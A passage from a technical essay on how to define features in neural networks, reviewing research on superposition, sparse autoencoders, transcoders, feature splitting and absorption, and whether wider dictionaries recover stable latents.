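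Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human judgments instead. One of their reasons for expecting larger models to be more interpretable was that these models can dedicate more units to features without superposition, which is much the same as the reasoning behind the definition. They showed participants images that strongly and weakly excited a unit, then asked which of two new images would excite it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine models.

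People were right about 80% of the time with natural reference images, and model size made no practical difference. Two modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the study. These results count against the simplest version of the idea, that any increase in size makes units easier to interpret. But the largest model had only about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the models differed in architecture and training. Many of the units were outputs of layers without a nonlinearity, so not all of them were neurons in the definition's sense. The main task used the images that produced the most extreme responses, so a unit with one dominant meaning and several weaker ones could still score well.

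Two papers go further and report that monosemantic neurons become less common in larger language models. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated the French experiment on three Pythia models and also found that turning off a French neuron did less damage in the larger ones. They propose that the decline of monosemantic neurons is a key reason why larger models perform better. But their result doesn't show such a decline, because turning off the neuron mainly affected French in all three models. This suggests that French has a fairly dedicated neuron at every size they tried.

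The follow-up has more direct evidence. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, sampled 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models and scored how far each neuron's activation z departs from its mean:

(z − mean)² / variance

They averaged this score over the inputs with each label, such as one of nine languages, and kept the label with the highest average. The typical highest average fell as the models grew.

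The score depends heavily on the labels. Suppose the nine languages are equally common. A neuron that is on only for French averages 8 on French text. A neuron that responds only to numbers, and equally often in every language, averages 1 for every label, the same as a neuron with no preference. So if larger models have more neurons for specialised properties that aren't on the list of labels, the score falls even if each neuron has a single meaning. The results show that the typical neuron in a larger model is less tied to these labels, but they don't establish a decline in monosemantic neurons.

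Even taken at face value, a falling average is compatible with a growing number of dedicated neurons. Suppose a small model has 40,000 neurons, of which 10% recur, and a large one has 2 million, of which 2% recur. Suppose also that the monosemantic proportion rises from 60% to 80% among recurring neurons and falls from 20% to 10% among the rest:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |
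| Recurring neurons | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Recurring and monosemantic | 2,400 | 32,000 |
| Monosemantic share of all neurons | 24% | 11.4% |

These percentages are invented, but they change in the same directions as those Dravid and colleagues found in vision models. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about 100 recurring ones from the small model and only about 20 from the large one, so the average would mostly describe the other neurons. That average matters to someone who wants to understand a whole network. The some-size and every-larger-size readings, though, concern the number of features with their own neuron, and the evidence suggests that this number grows with network size.

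### Whether wider language models leave superposition

The share of dedicated neurons could approach 100% only if superposition disappeared at some size. Liu, Liu and Gore looked for superposition in four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025). They examined the final matrix, which converts the residual stream into a prediction and contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They treated each token as a feature, which gave them a known list of features.

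The models had tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, so they couldn't have kept all the tokens' directions at right angles. The average squared overlap between two tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width of the residual stream, as one would expect if the directions were chosen at random. Widening the stream therefore seems to reduce interference between tokens in general, but this result doesn't show that particular tokens get their own dimensions.

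For 50,000 token directions of equal length with an average squared overlap of 1/m, the dimensionality measure from earlier gives each token about 2% of a dimension at a width of 1,000 and about 7% at a width of 4,000. A token's share grows with width but remains far from a full dimension.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the 2022 toy model in which they controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero. With strong decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, generally the most frequent ones. When they reversed the setting so that it pushed each feature's direction towards a length of one, the network represented nearly all the features, with some overlap. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss. This suggests that training would do little to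 move a language model out of superposition just because the model is wider, as long as there is more to represent.

This evidence bears on the definition only indirectly. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates aren't neurons, and tokens are much simpler than most of the properties researchers hope to find. The MLP layers could in principle have many neurons that each represent a single feature while the tokens remain in superposition at the output.

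### Adding neurons but not connections

In all these models, a wider layer also has more connections, so the network can easily spread a feature over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most connections removed. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero.

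Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. In sparse networks, these parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with the same loss. Making a sparse network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both better at predicting code and easier to interpret. Each neuron in the wider network has fewer connections, which makes it harder to use many neurons for one concept.

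This is some of the best evidence that extra neurons can lead to cleaner representations, though Gao and colleagues measured the size of the circuits, not the number of features with their own neuron. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can also be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary networks. The definition could specify sparse connections as part of the training method, but such networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability. Features defined this way would also be features of an unusual kind of network, and ordinary networks may not represent the same ones.

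Gao and colleagues describe two neurons in such a network's circuit for the quotation mark task. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In effect, these are the sum and the difference of "double" and "single", the same kind of combination as cat+car and cat−car, which the definition was supposed to exclude. The combinations are useful here because the network needs one signal to find where the string began and another to copy the type of mark. If networks reliably learned these two neurons, the definition would count "quotation mark" and "type of quotation mark" as features. That seems right for this task, but it means having plenty of neurons doesn't by itself favour "double" and "single" over their sum and difference.

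Some neurons in these networks remain polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where a concept may be spread over a few neurons that also do other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition might always be advantageous. They also suggest that the networks may still be too narrow, since their layers have thousands of neurons while typical sparse autoencoders have millions of latents.

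## Can a wide sparse dictionary stand in for the larger network?

Nobody has trained the much larger network described in the 2022 definition, but researchers do train dictionaries with millions of latents. This takes far less compute, because a dictionary only has to learn from the activations of an existing network. If a dictionary could stand in for the larger network, researchers could look for a feature's latent without anyone having to build a network that gives the feature its own neuron.

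### From neurons to latents

Let x be the activations of a layer. The sparse autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues used computes a list of latents f, and from these the rebuilt activations x′:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c),  x′ = W₂f + b

Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ, where the second term penalises latent activity. The ReLU acts on each latent separately, so the latents have a privileged basis, just as neurons do. Bricken and colleagues describe the design as very similar to the MLP layers of a language model. They preferred it partly for this similarity, because more powerful methods might extract features that the model itself can't recover from its activations.

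The training objective also avoids two causes of shared neurons. The penalty on activity can favour dedicated units when there are enough of them, and squared error doesn't reward sharing the way cross-entropy can. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that "there is some idealized set of features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would return. A smaller dictionary would cover roughly the same properties with fewer, less specific latents. If we treat this conjecture as a definition, a feature of a network is a property to which a sufficiently wide dictionary, trained on that network's activations, would reliably dedicate a latent. Here a latent in the dictionary replaces the neuron in the larger network. The some-size and every-larger-size readings still apply, with N as the number of latents.

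One practical advantage of this version is that two dictionaries for the same layer have directions in the same space, so one can measure the angle between their latents, which is impossible for neurons in networks of different widths. This version also partly answers Lewis's argument about duplicates. Two networks with identical weights produce identical activations on the same text, so dictionaries trained in the same way would give them the same features, although someone still has to choose the text.

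### How often a concept must occur

The best evidence on what "sufficiently wide" means for a dictionary comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which concepts had a latent. They gave the model a short text such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass, but the same explanation with "such as" instead of "especially" would not.

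They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each name occurs in text like the dictionaries' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that still respond to anything after training:

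| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | about 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues expect the required training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, since learning each latent probably takes a certain number of examples of its concept. Computation grows with the product of the number of latents and the amount of data, so 100 times as many latents would need about 10,000 times the computation.

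The order in which concepts get latents may differ from the order in which they would get neurons. In the toy models, a sparse feature needed importance, not just frequency, to get its own dimension. Among the nouns that Templeton and colleagues tested, frequency was a good predictor of whether a noun had a latent. A rare concept that strongly affects a model's predictions could therefore get a neuron in a moderately larger network and still have no latent in an enormous dictionary. It is also unclear whether the order of latents depends on the model's training data or the dictionary's. Sonnet and the dictionaries learned from similar text, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. If the dictionary's data determines the order, training the dictionary on chemistry papers would add rare elements to the list of features without any change to the model.

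Information can be present even when the dictionary has no latent dedicated to it. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model contains many more features than they found. They also point out that several latents can specify a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

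### Imitating a layer's computation

An autoencoder tries to reproduce its own input, so it does none of the network's work. The imagined larger network would compute things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied a closer substitute called a transcoder. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

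loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here T(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ is the activity of latent i. A transcoder is in effect a wider MLP layer with sparse activity, trained to imitate the original one. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an autoencoder and tried to interpret them without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents, so imitating the computation didn't make the latents harder to understand.

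Connections between transcoder latents are also easier to interpret than those between polysemantic neurons. The direct connection from a latent in one layer to a latent in a later layer is a single number, the dot product of two learned vectors, and is the same for every input. The same method also gives connections from vocabulary tokens to latents. For one latent in GPT-2, the tokens with the strongest connections included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it represents Eastern European surnames, even without looking at the texts that activate it.

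In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP neurons in all layers at once with a cross-layer transcoder, and called the result a replacement model. Each latent in the transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million latents in total, and its top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

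For any single prompt, researchers can make the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly by adding whatever correction each layer needs and holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they have in the original model. The result can be viewed as "a very large fully connected neural network" made of latents. This is probably the closest thing researchers have built to the network that a small model supposedly simulates. But the match depends on the corrections, and each new prompt needs new ones.

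A match in outputs also doesn't show that the two networks work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of latents in the original model and compared the effects with those the replacement predicted. The predictions were reasonably good for a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later. The replacement's design may contribute to this, since a latent that writes to every later layer could do in one step what the original does in several.

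Even good substitutes predict text worse than the network they replace, whereas a larger network would normally predict it better. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4 and replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. The loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero. The dictionary scores 98.2% on this measure, meaning it avoids 98.2% of that rise. Gao and colleagues think the measure is too lenient, because zeroing a whole layer's activations is so harmful that even a poor explanation scores highly.

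### What the small network lacks

The latents depend on the text only through the activations x. If a small network has the same activations for a poodle and a beagle, no dictionary trained on it can have a latent for "poodle", however wide the dictionary is.

The dictionary version is therefore closest to the simulated-network reading. It is a poor test of the 2022 definition as written. Under that definition, "poodle" is a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron for it.

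Gao and colleagues found a sign that larger models represent more properties. In a series of models built like GPT-4, the larger ones needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents. They might also need more latents because their activations have more dimensions to reconstruct.

A dictionary can also miss directions that the small network uses. Squared error gives most weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot, but a direction with little variation may still matter to later layers. A latent might also reflect a pattern in the text that the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues checked for this with a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent is active. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, so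 this latent is connected to something the network does.

It is harder to be confident about a whole dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points during training score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. High scores on those evaluations are therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own features.

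### Dictionaries that are too wide

The conjecture about an idealised set has a problem at unlimited width. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders that keep only the k most active latents for each input. They note in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point in the activation space. Because they scale all activations to length 1, each activation vector is a direction, and some latent points in that direction. The error is zero with only one latent active, which is the best possible result by the usual measures. They call this solution "structure-less and uninteresting". With their choice of starting weights, an infinitely wide autoencoder would be optimal before any training.

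Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a slightly different version of this point in a post, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Crediting Leo Gao, he says that a wide enough dictionary could learn one latent for each datapoint. He compares such a dictionary to the number system in a Borges story, in which every number has its own name and the names follow no rule.

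Every datapoint would then count as a feature under the some-size reading. Under the every-larger-size reading, perhaps nothing would, since a dictionary that already has a latent for each French sentence isn't guaranteed to have one for French. So the dictionary version needs a width that is large enough but not too large, while the 2022 definition needs only a large enough network. Wide networks can also memorise training examples, but unlimited data would discourage that. More data doesn't help with a dictionary, because latents that fill the whole space can rebuild new activations as well as old ones.

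Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The largest that Bricken and colleagues trained had about 61,000 training samples for every latent, and the GPT-4 dictionary had about 2,500.

### Nine latents for six properties

Smith gives another example, which requires far less than unlimited width. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. The network represents six properties, but a wide enough dictionary could learn nine latents, one for each combination.

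The dictionary's limited width might keep training from reaching such solutions, but the penalty on active latents can favour them. Suppose the six properties have directions of length 1, all at right angles. To rebuild a blue square, the six-latent dictionary uses "blue" and "square", each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. The nine-latent dictionary uses only "blue square", whose direction lies halfway between the two, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. A single ReLU can detect this combination by staying at zero when only one of the two properties is present. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so the penalty gives the nine-latent dictionary the lower loss.

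Limited width does discourage latents for combinations, because each one takes the place of a latent for something new. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the dictionary already has latents for "blue" and "square". A latent for a new property of strength 1 removes an error of 1 whenever the property occurs and adds a penalty of about 0.1, for a gain of about 0.9. A latent for "blue square" reduces the penalty by 0.1 × (2 − 1.41), or about 0.06. The combination is the better use of a latent only if it occurs more than about 15 times as often as the new property.

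That protection weakens as the dictionary grows, because the properties that still lack a latent become rarer. In the largest dictionary for Sonnet, a concept that occurs about once in 12 million tokens has an even chance of having a latent. If the same ratio applied there, any combination that occurs more than once in 800,000 tokens would be worth giving a latent before those concepts. Many combinations of ordinary properties must be more common than that. These figures are only illustrative, since they depend on λ and on how strongly each property is present.

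*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses the competition for latents more formally. If every property is either on or off, the best dictionary with N latents assigns one latent to each of the N most common properties. This supports the reply to Smith and roughly agrees with what Templeton and colleagues found. But the analysis assumes that each latent's direction belongs to only one property, which excludes latents like "blue square".

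The same paper shows another way a dictionary of limited width might fail. Some properties, such as the orientation of a curve, vary continuously, and a network may represent their values as points on a circle instead of along a line. A dictionary can then keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with latents for narrower and narrower arcs. In a simulation where the most common property behaved like this and all the others were on or off, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million properties, because nearly all the other latents went to the one continuous property. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries do this. When they varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their angle, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped helping.

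### Whether there are properties to find

Smith also objects more broadly that the 2022 definition makes sense only if there really are distinct "properties of the input" and a large enough network would give each of them a single direction. He doubts that the world divides so neatly, since even "dog" might be a compound of breeds. Some of a network's variables may not be about the input. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, and a network might have a similar variable that makes sense only as part of a procedure.

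A system can also behave as if it knows something without representing it anywhere. Smith's example is a chess program that prefers one move to another because of a deep search through possible continuations. The program represents the decision but may not represent the reasons for it anywhere. Similarly, Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but this shows that the dictionary is missing features only if the model must have a direction for everything it can recall.

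The chess example need not refute the definition, because defining a feature doesn't imply that features account for everything a network does. Whether distinct properties exist is partly an empirical question, and curve detectors and the neurons that recur across language models suggest that at least some do. Dictionaries provide weaker evidence, since an autoencoder returns a list of latents whether or not the network uses distinct properties.

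Smith works on sparse autoencoders and accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but he doubts that a catalogue of these directions would be a complete description. If he is right, this undermines the hope of ruling out deception by checking every feature more than it undermines the definition, because a model could pursue a goal through many separate habits without any single direction that represents the goal.

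## What happens to a feature when the dictionary is made wider?

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents for a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that seemed to respond to every part of such strings. They found three base64 latents in a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the same layer and many more in one of 16,384, a pattern they called feature splitting.

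If the definition is applied to latents instead of neurons, splitting can make its readings give different results. A property whose latent disappears in wider dictionaries is a feature under the some-size reading, but not under the every-larger-size reading unless the latent comes back.

Two of the three base64 latents were easy to describe because one responded more to letters and the other to digits. The third was hard to explain until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. The strings that activated it most decoded to readable ASCII text, unlike those that most activated the other two. Together, the three latents seemed to cover everything the single latent had covered.

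Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing through the three dictionaries and found that latents could merge as well as split as the dictionary got wider, so the splits don't form a tree. The new latents also had more specific effects. One latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A more specific one from a wider dictionary, for "the" in machine learning texts, raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

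### Three reasons for a latent to split

Sometimes a wider dictionary picks up a distinction that the network itself makes. The base64 latent for encoded text is probably one example. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives another harmless example, in which a dictionary for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B had one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone looking for all tokens that start with the letter can check both latents.

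A latent can also split simply because using fewer latents at a time lowers the sparsity penalty. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the "blue square" latent replaces "blue" and "square" without representing anything new.

In the remaining mechanism, which Chanin and colleagues named absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to activate in some cases it should cover. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each direction would activate both on the word "short", for a total activity of 2. Because "short" always starts with S, the dictionary can instead point its "short" latent halfway between the two directions and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect and, as with "blue square", the total activity falls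 to about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent still responds to "sand" and "silver", so it looks like a clean detector, but it unexpectedly misses "short".

Unlike "blue square", absorption doesn't need an extra latent, so a dictionary's limited width doesn't prevent it once the dictionary has a latent for "short". A wider dictionary also tends to have more latents for single words, and each can create another gap.

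Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four features at right angles and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only when the most common feature was also present. After training, the latent for the common feature did not activate when the rarer feature was present, while the latents for the other two features were as clean as before.

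### Gaps in real dictionaries

First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every word. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on Gemma's activations and compared it with the latent that matched it best. No dictionary did as well as the probes. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S but didn't respond to "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and Gemma could spell it.

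A different latent responded to "short". Its direction aligned with the probe only about a fifth as well as the main S latent's did, but it was about five times as active on this word as the main latent is when it fires, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activations. Removing this latent harmed Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other. When Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing what was left had no significant effect. So Gemma was using "starts with S" on this word, even though the latent that appears to stand for it was inactive.

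Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The true rate is probably higher than the measured rate, because a case counted only if the main latents did not activate at all and a single other latent clearly activated in their place.

If a feature must have a dedicated latent that responds to every case, absorption makes "starts with S" less likely to qualify as the dictionary gets wider, even though Gemma represents and uses the property. This is a weakness of using dictionaries as substitutes for larger networks. Dictionaries are trained with a kind of sparsity penalty that ordinary language-model training lacks, so a latent's failure to respond to some cases is little reason to think that a wider Gemma would lack a neuron for the property.

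### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a wider dictionary is new by moving latents from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a wider dictionary to a narrower one lowers the reconstruction error, the narrower dictionary was missing some information, and they call the latent novel. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already had the information and the reconstruction now counts it twice. In that case, they replaced the duplicated latents with the new one.

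In GPT-2, latents tended to be novel if their cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 had close counterparts. If nearly all of the original 768 latents had at least one successor, splitting produced only about 110 of the added latents.

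This may underestimate splitting, because a specialised version of an old latent can also count as novel. Suppose the narrower dictionary has a latent for "dog", and the wider one has a latent for labradors whose direction combines a units of "dog" with b units of "labrador", at right angles to each other. On a picture of a labrador, the narrower dictionary misses the labrador part, leaving a squared error of b². Adding the new latent supplies that part but counts the dog part twice, leaving an error of a². The error therefore falls, and the new latent counts as novel, whenever b is greater than a, even if the new latent also represents part of what the "dog" latent used to represent. This happens exactly when the cosine similarity between the two latents is below 1/√2, or about 0.71, which could explain the cutoff that Leask and colleagues found by experiment.

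Some latents in the wider dictionaries each resembled several latents in the narrower ones, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents. So Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, rather than on a network's activations. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them for each latent. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, astronomy, and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce a part like the last one. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the same size as the second autoencoder.

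However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so "Einstein" may include more than the parts the method found.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width makes a dictionary both complete and composed of indivisible units. The definition doesn't need such a width, since both the some-size and the every-larger-size readings allow a rare property to count as a feature even if it gets a latent only in wider dictionaries. It doesn't require features to be indivisible either. If "Einstein" has a latent at every width beyond some threshold, it counts as a feature under the every-larger-size reading, even if it has parts. But "blue square" would count on the same condition, and that is harder to accept.

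### Why a sparsity penalty breaks up hierarchies

Better training would not remove these gaps. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the best possible dictionaries under the usual objective, which adds squared error to a penalty on total activity. For any two latents in such a dictionary, each is sometimes active without the other. The dictionary therefore cannot have one latent for all dogs and another for labradors, because the labrador latent would be active only when the dog latent was.

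Suppose a dictionary has a dog latent and a labrador latent whose directions are at right angles, and each has an activity of 1 on a picture of a labrador. If we tilt the labrador latent so that it also supplies a small amount ε of the dog direction, the dog latent's activity can fall by ε, while the labrador latent's activity rises only to √(1 + ε²), or about 1 + ε²/2. The reconstruction is the same, but the total activity is lower, and so is the sparsity penalty. Since every labrador is a dog, the tilt never adds the dog direction to a picture without a dog. Tilting further keeps lowering the penalty until the dog latent is inactive on labradors. It then represents only dogs other than labradors, which is called absorption. If every breed has its own latent, the dog latent is no longer needed, and it has split completely.

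Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs of latents in an existing GPT-2 dictionary and found none that broke the rule. Some pairs did break it when the same dictionary processed French, German or computer code, which differed from its training text. So the rule doesn't automatically hold for every dictionary on every text.

Dorrell shows that, with unlimited width, splitting can continue until the best dictionary has a separate latent for every direction in which the data lie, measured from the dictionary's constant b. Splitting stops earlier if every remaining error is too small to justify the added penalty. For an input with an error of length r, a new latent with a small activity a reduces the squared error by about 2ra and adds λa to the penalty, so it helps only if r is greater than λ/2.

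In this ideal case, "dog" permanently loses its latent, so it doesn't count as a feature if a feature must have its own latent at every larger size. "Labrador" may not count either, once the dictionary divides labradors by colour and pose.

### Latents that persist or return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the opposite prediction from different assumptions. They suppose that each activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of "atomic" features. The dictionary may also use K latents at a time, and it gains nothing by using fewer. Their main result, the recovery principle, guarantees that a dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

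pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities over all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's width. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary widens, so a feature that meets the condition at one width also meets it at every larger width. The recovery principle is therefore close to a proof of the every-larger-size reading, with latents in place of neurons.

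For example, suppose the probabilities fall as 1/rank² and C is 1. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the guarantee covers about the √m most common features. A dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed about 100 features and a dictionary of a million about 1,000, so the guaranteed share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries recovered a much larger share in simulations, which suggests that the guarantee is weaker than it needs to be.

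The principle has several other conditions:

- No feature may always accompany another, since a dictionary couldn't then separate them.
- The strengths of the active features must vary over their whole range and not too unevenly.
- The dictionary must have a loss close to the lowest possible and fewer latents than there are features.
- Its directions must be distinct enough that one can work out which latents produced a given vector.

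The extreme solution in Dorrell's analysis would usually contain many nearly parallel latents, so the condition on distinct directions excludes it, but ordinary training doesn't. Dorrell's objective rewards every reduction in total activity, while Peng and colleagues only limit the number of active latents.

A hierarchy breaks the condition that no feature always accompanies another, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for families of one broad feature and two specific ones. A wide enough dictionary again has a latent for the broad feature and one for each specific feature. They assume that a specific feature can be stronger than the broad one, in which case absorption causes reconstruction errors. If "labrador" has strength 0.9 in a picture and "dog" has 0.3, a latent that supplies equal amounts of both adds too much "dog", and the dog latent can't have a negative activity to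 correct it. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, every active feature had a strength of exactly 1, so this problem couldn't arise. Whether absorption is worthwhile in a real network therefore depends partly on how much the strengths vary.

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, one from Google and one from Nvidia. They trained dictionaries at nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents, and counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Of the 4,096 latents in one dictionary for Google's model, 72.6% had a match at all five larger widths, compared with 69.4% for Nvidia's model. Latents that were active more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Wider dictionaries had about as many broad latents as narrower ones, and many more specific ones.

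A latent can keep its direction and still lose many of its cases, though. Peng and colleagues give an example from Google's model, where they looked for a latent that responds to the prefix "a". The table gives the share of cases with each longer prefix to which the main "a" latent responded:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
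| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, the latent still pointed mostly in the "a" direction, but it missed most of the cases with "ab", "ap" and "as", which had their own latents. Comparing only directions could lead us to count this latent as having survived, so Peng and colleagues also compared when the latents were active. By that measure, 59.7% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary for Google's model and 66.4% of those in the one for Nvidia's had a match at every larger width. These figures are better evidence for the every-larger-size reading than matching directions, because that reading concerns what a unit responds to. They still cover only widths up to 131,072 and dictionaries trained on the same texts.

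The "a" latent recovered almost all its cases in the widest dictionary. Peng and colleagues explain this using pets as an example. Suppose a dictionary has room for only one latent to cover "pet", "dog" and "cat". The best direction is then mostly "pet" with a little of the other two, and the latent responds to every pet. With room for two, the best choice is one latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no latent responds to pets in general. With room for three, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have its own latent.

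If this account is right, specific latents should stop overlapping once the broad one is separate, because they no longer need to share its direction. In Google's model, the median cosine similarity between the latents for different prefixes starting with "a" was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 latents and 0.008 in the widest one.

However, Peng and colleagues changed the limit on active latents as well as the width. They allowed 32 active latents per text in the four smallest dictionaries and 128 in the two largest. When they raised the limit to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the "a" latent no longer disappeared temporarily. So the lower limit was probably a more important cause of the loss than a shortage of latents.

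With the larger limit on how many latents may be active at once, "a" satisfies the every-larger-size reading over the whole range tested, but with the smaller limit it can do so only if the threshold is above 2,048 latents. A definition based on dictionaries therefore has to specify that limit. "Dog" had a similar history in the invented example of image networks, but these experiments used embedding vectors, which have no neurons, so they don't show that neurons would return in the same way.

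Broad latents also returned for properties other than the one prefix. Peng and colleagues labelled texts by place and by species at several levels, from general to specific. For each label, they chose the best latent using some of the texts and scored it on others. At every level, the average score was highest in the two widest dictionaries. The every-larger-size reading requires broad properties to gain or regain their latents in this way, although the average could rise even if some properties never recovered theirs.

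### Whether the number of latents levels off

If splitting went on forever, the number of latents in use should keep rising as the dictionary widens. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, using dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on networks with only 64 hidden neurons. The networks had learned three parity tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even.

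Bereska and colleagues didn't count latents directly. They calculated an effective number, F, from each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

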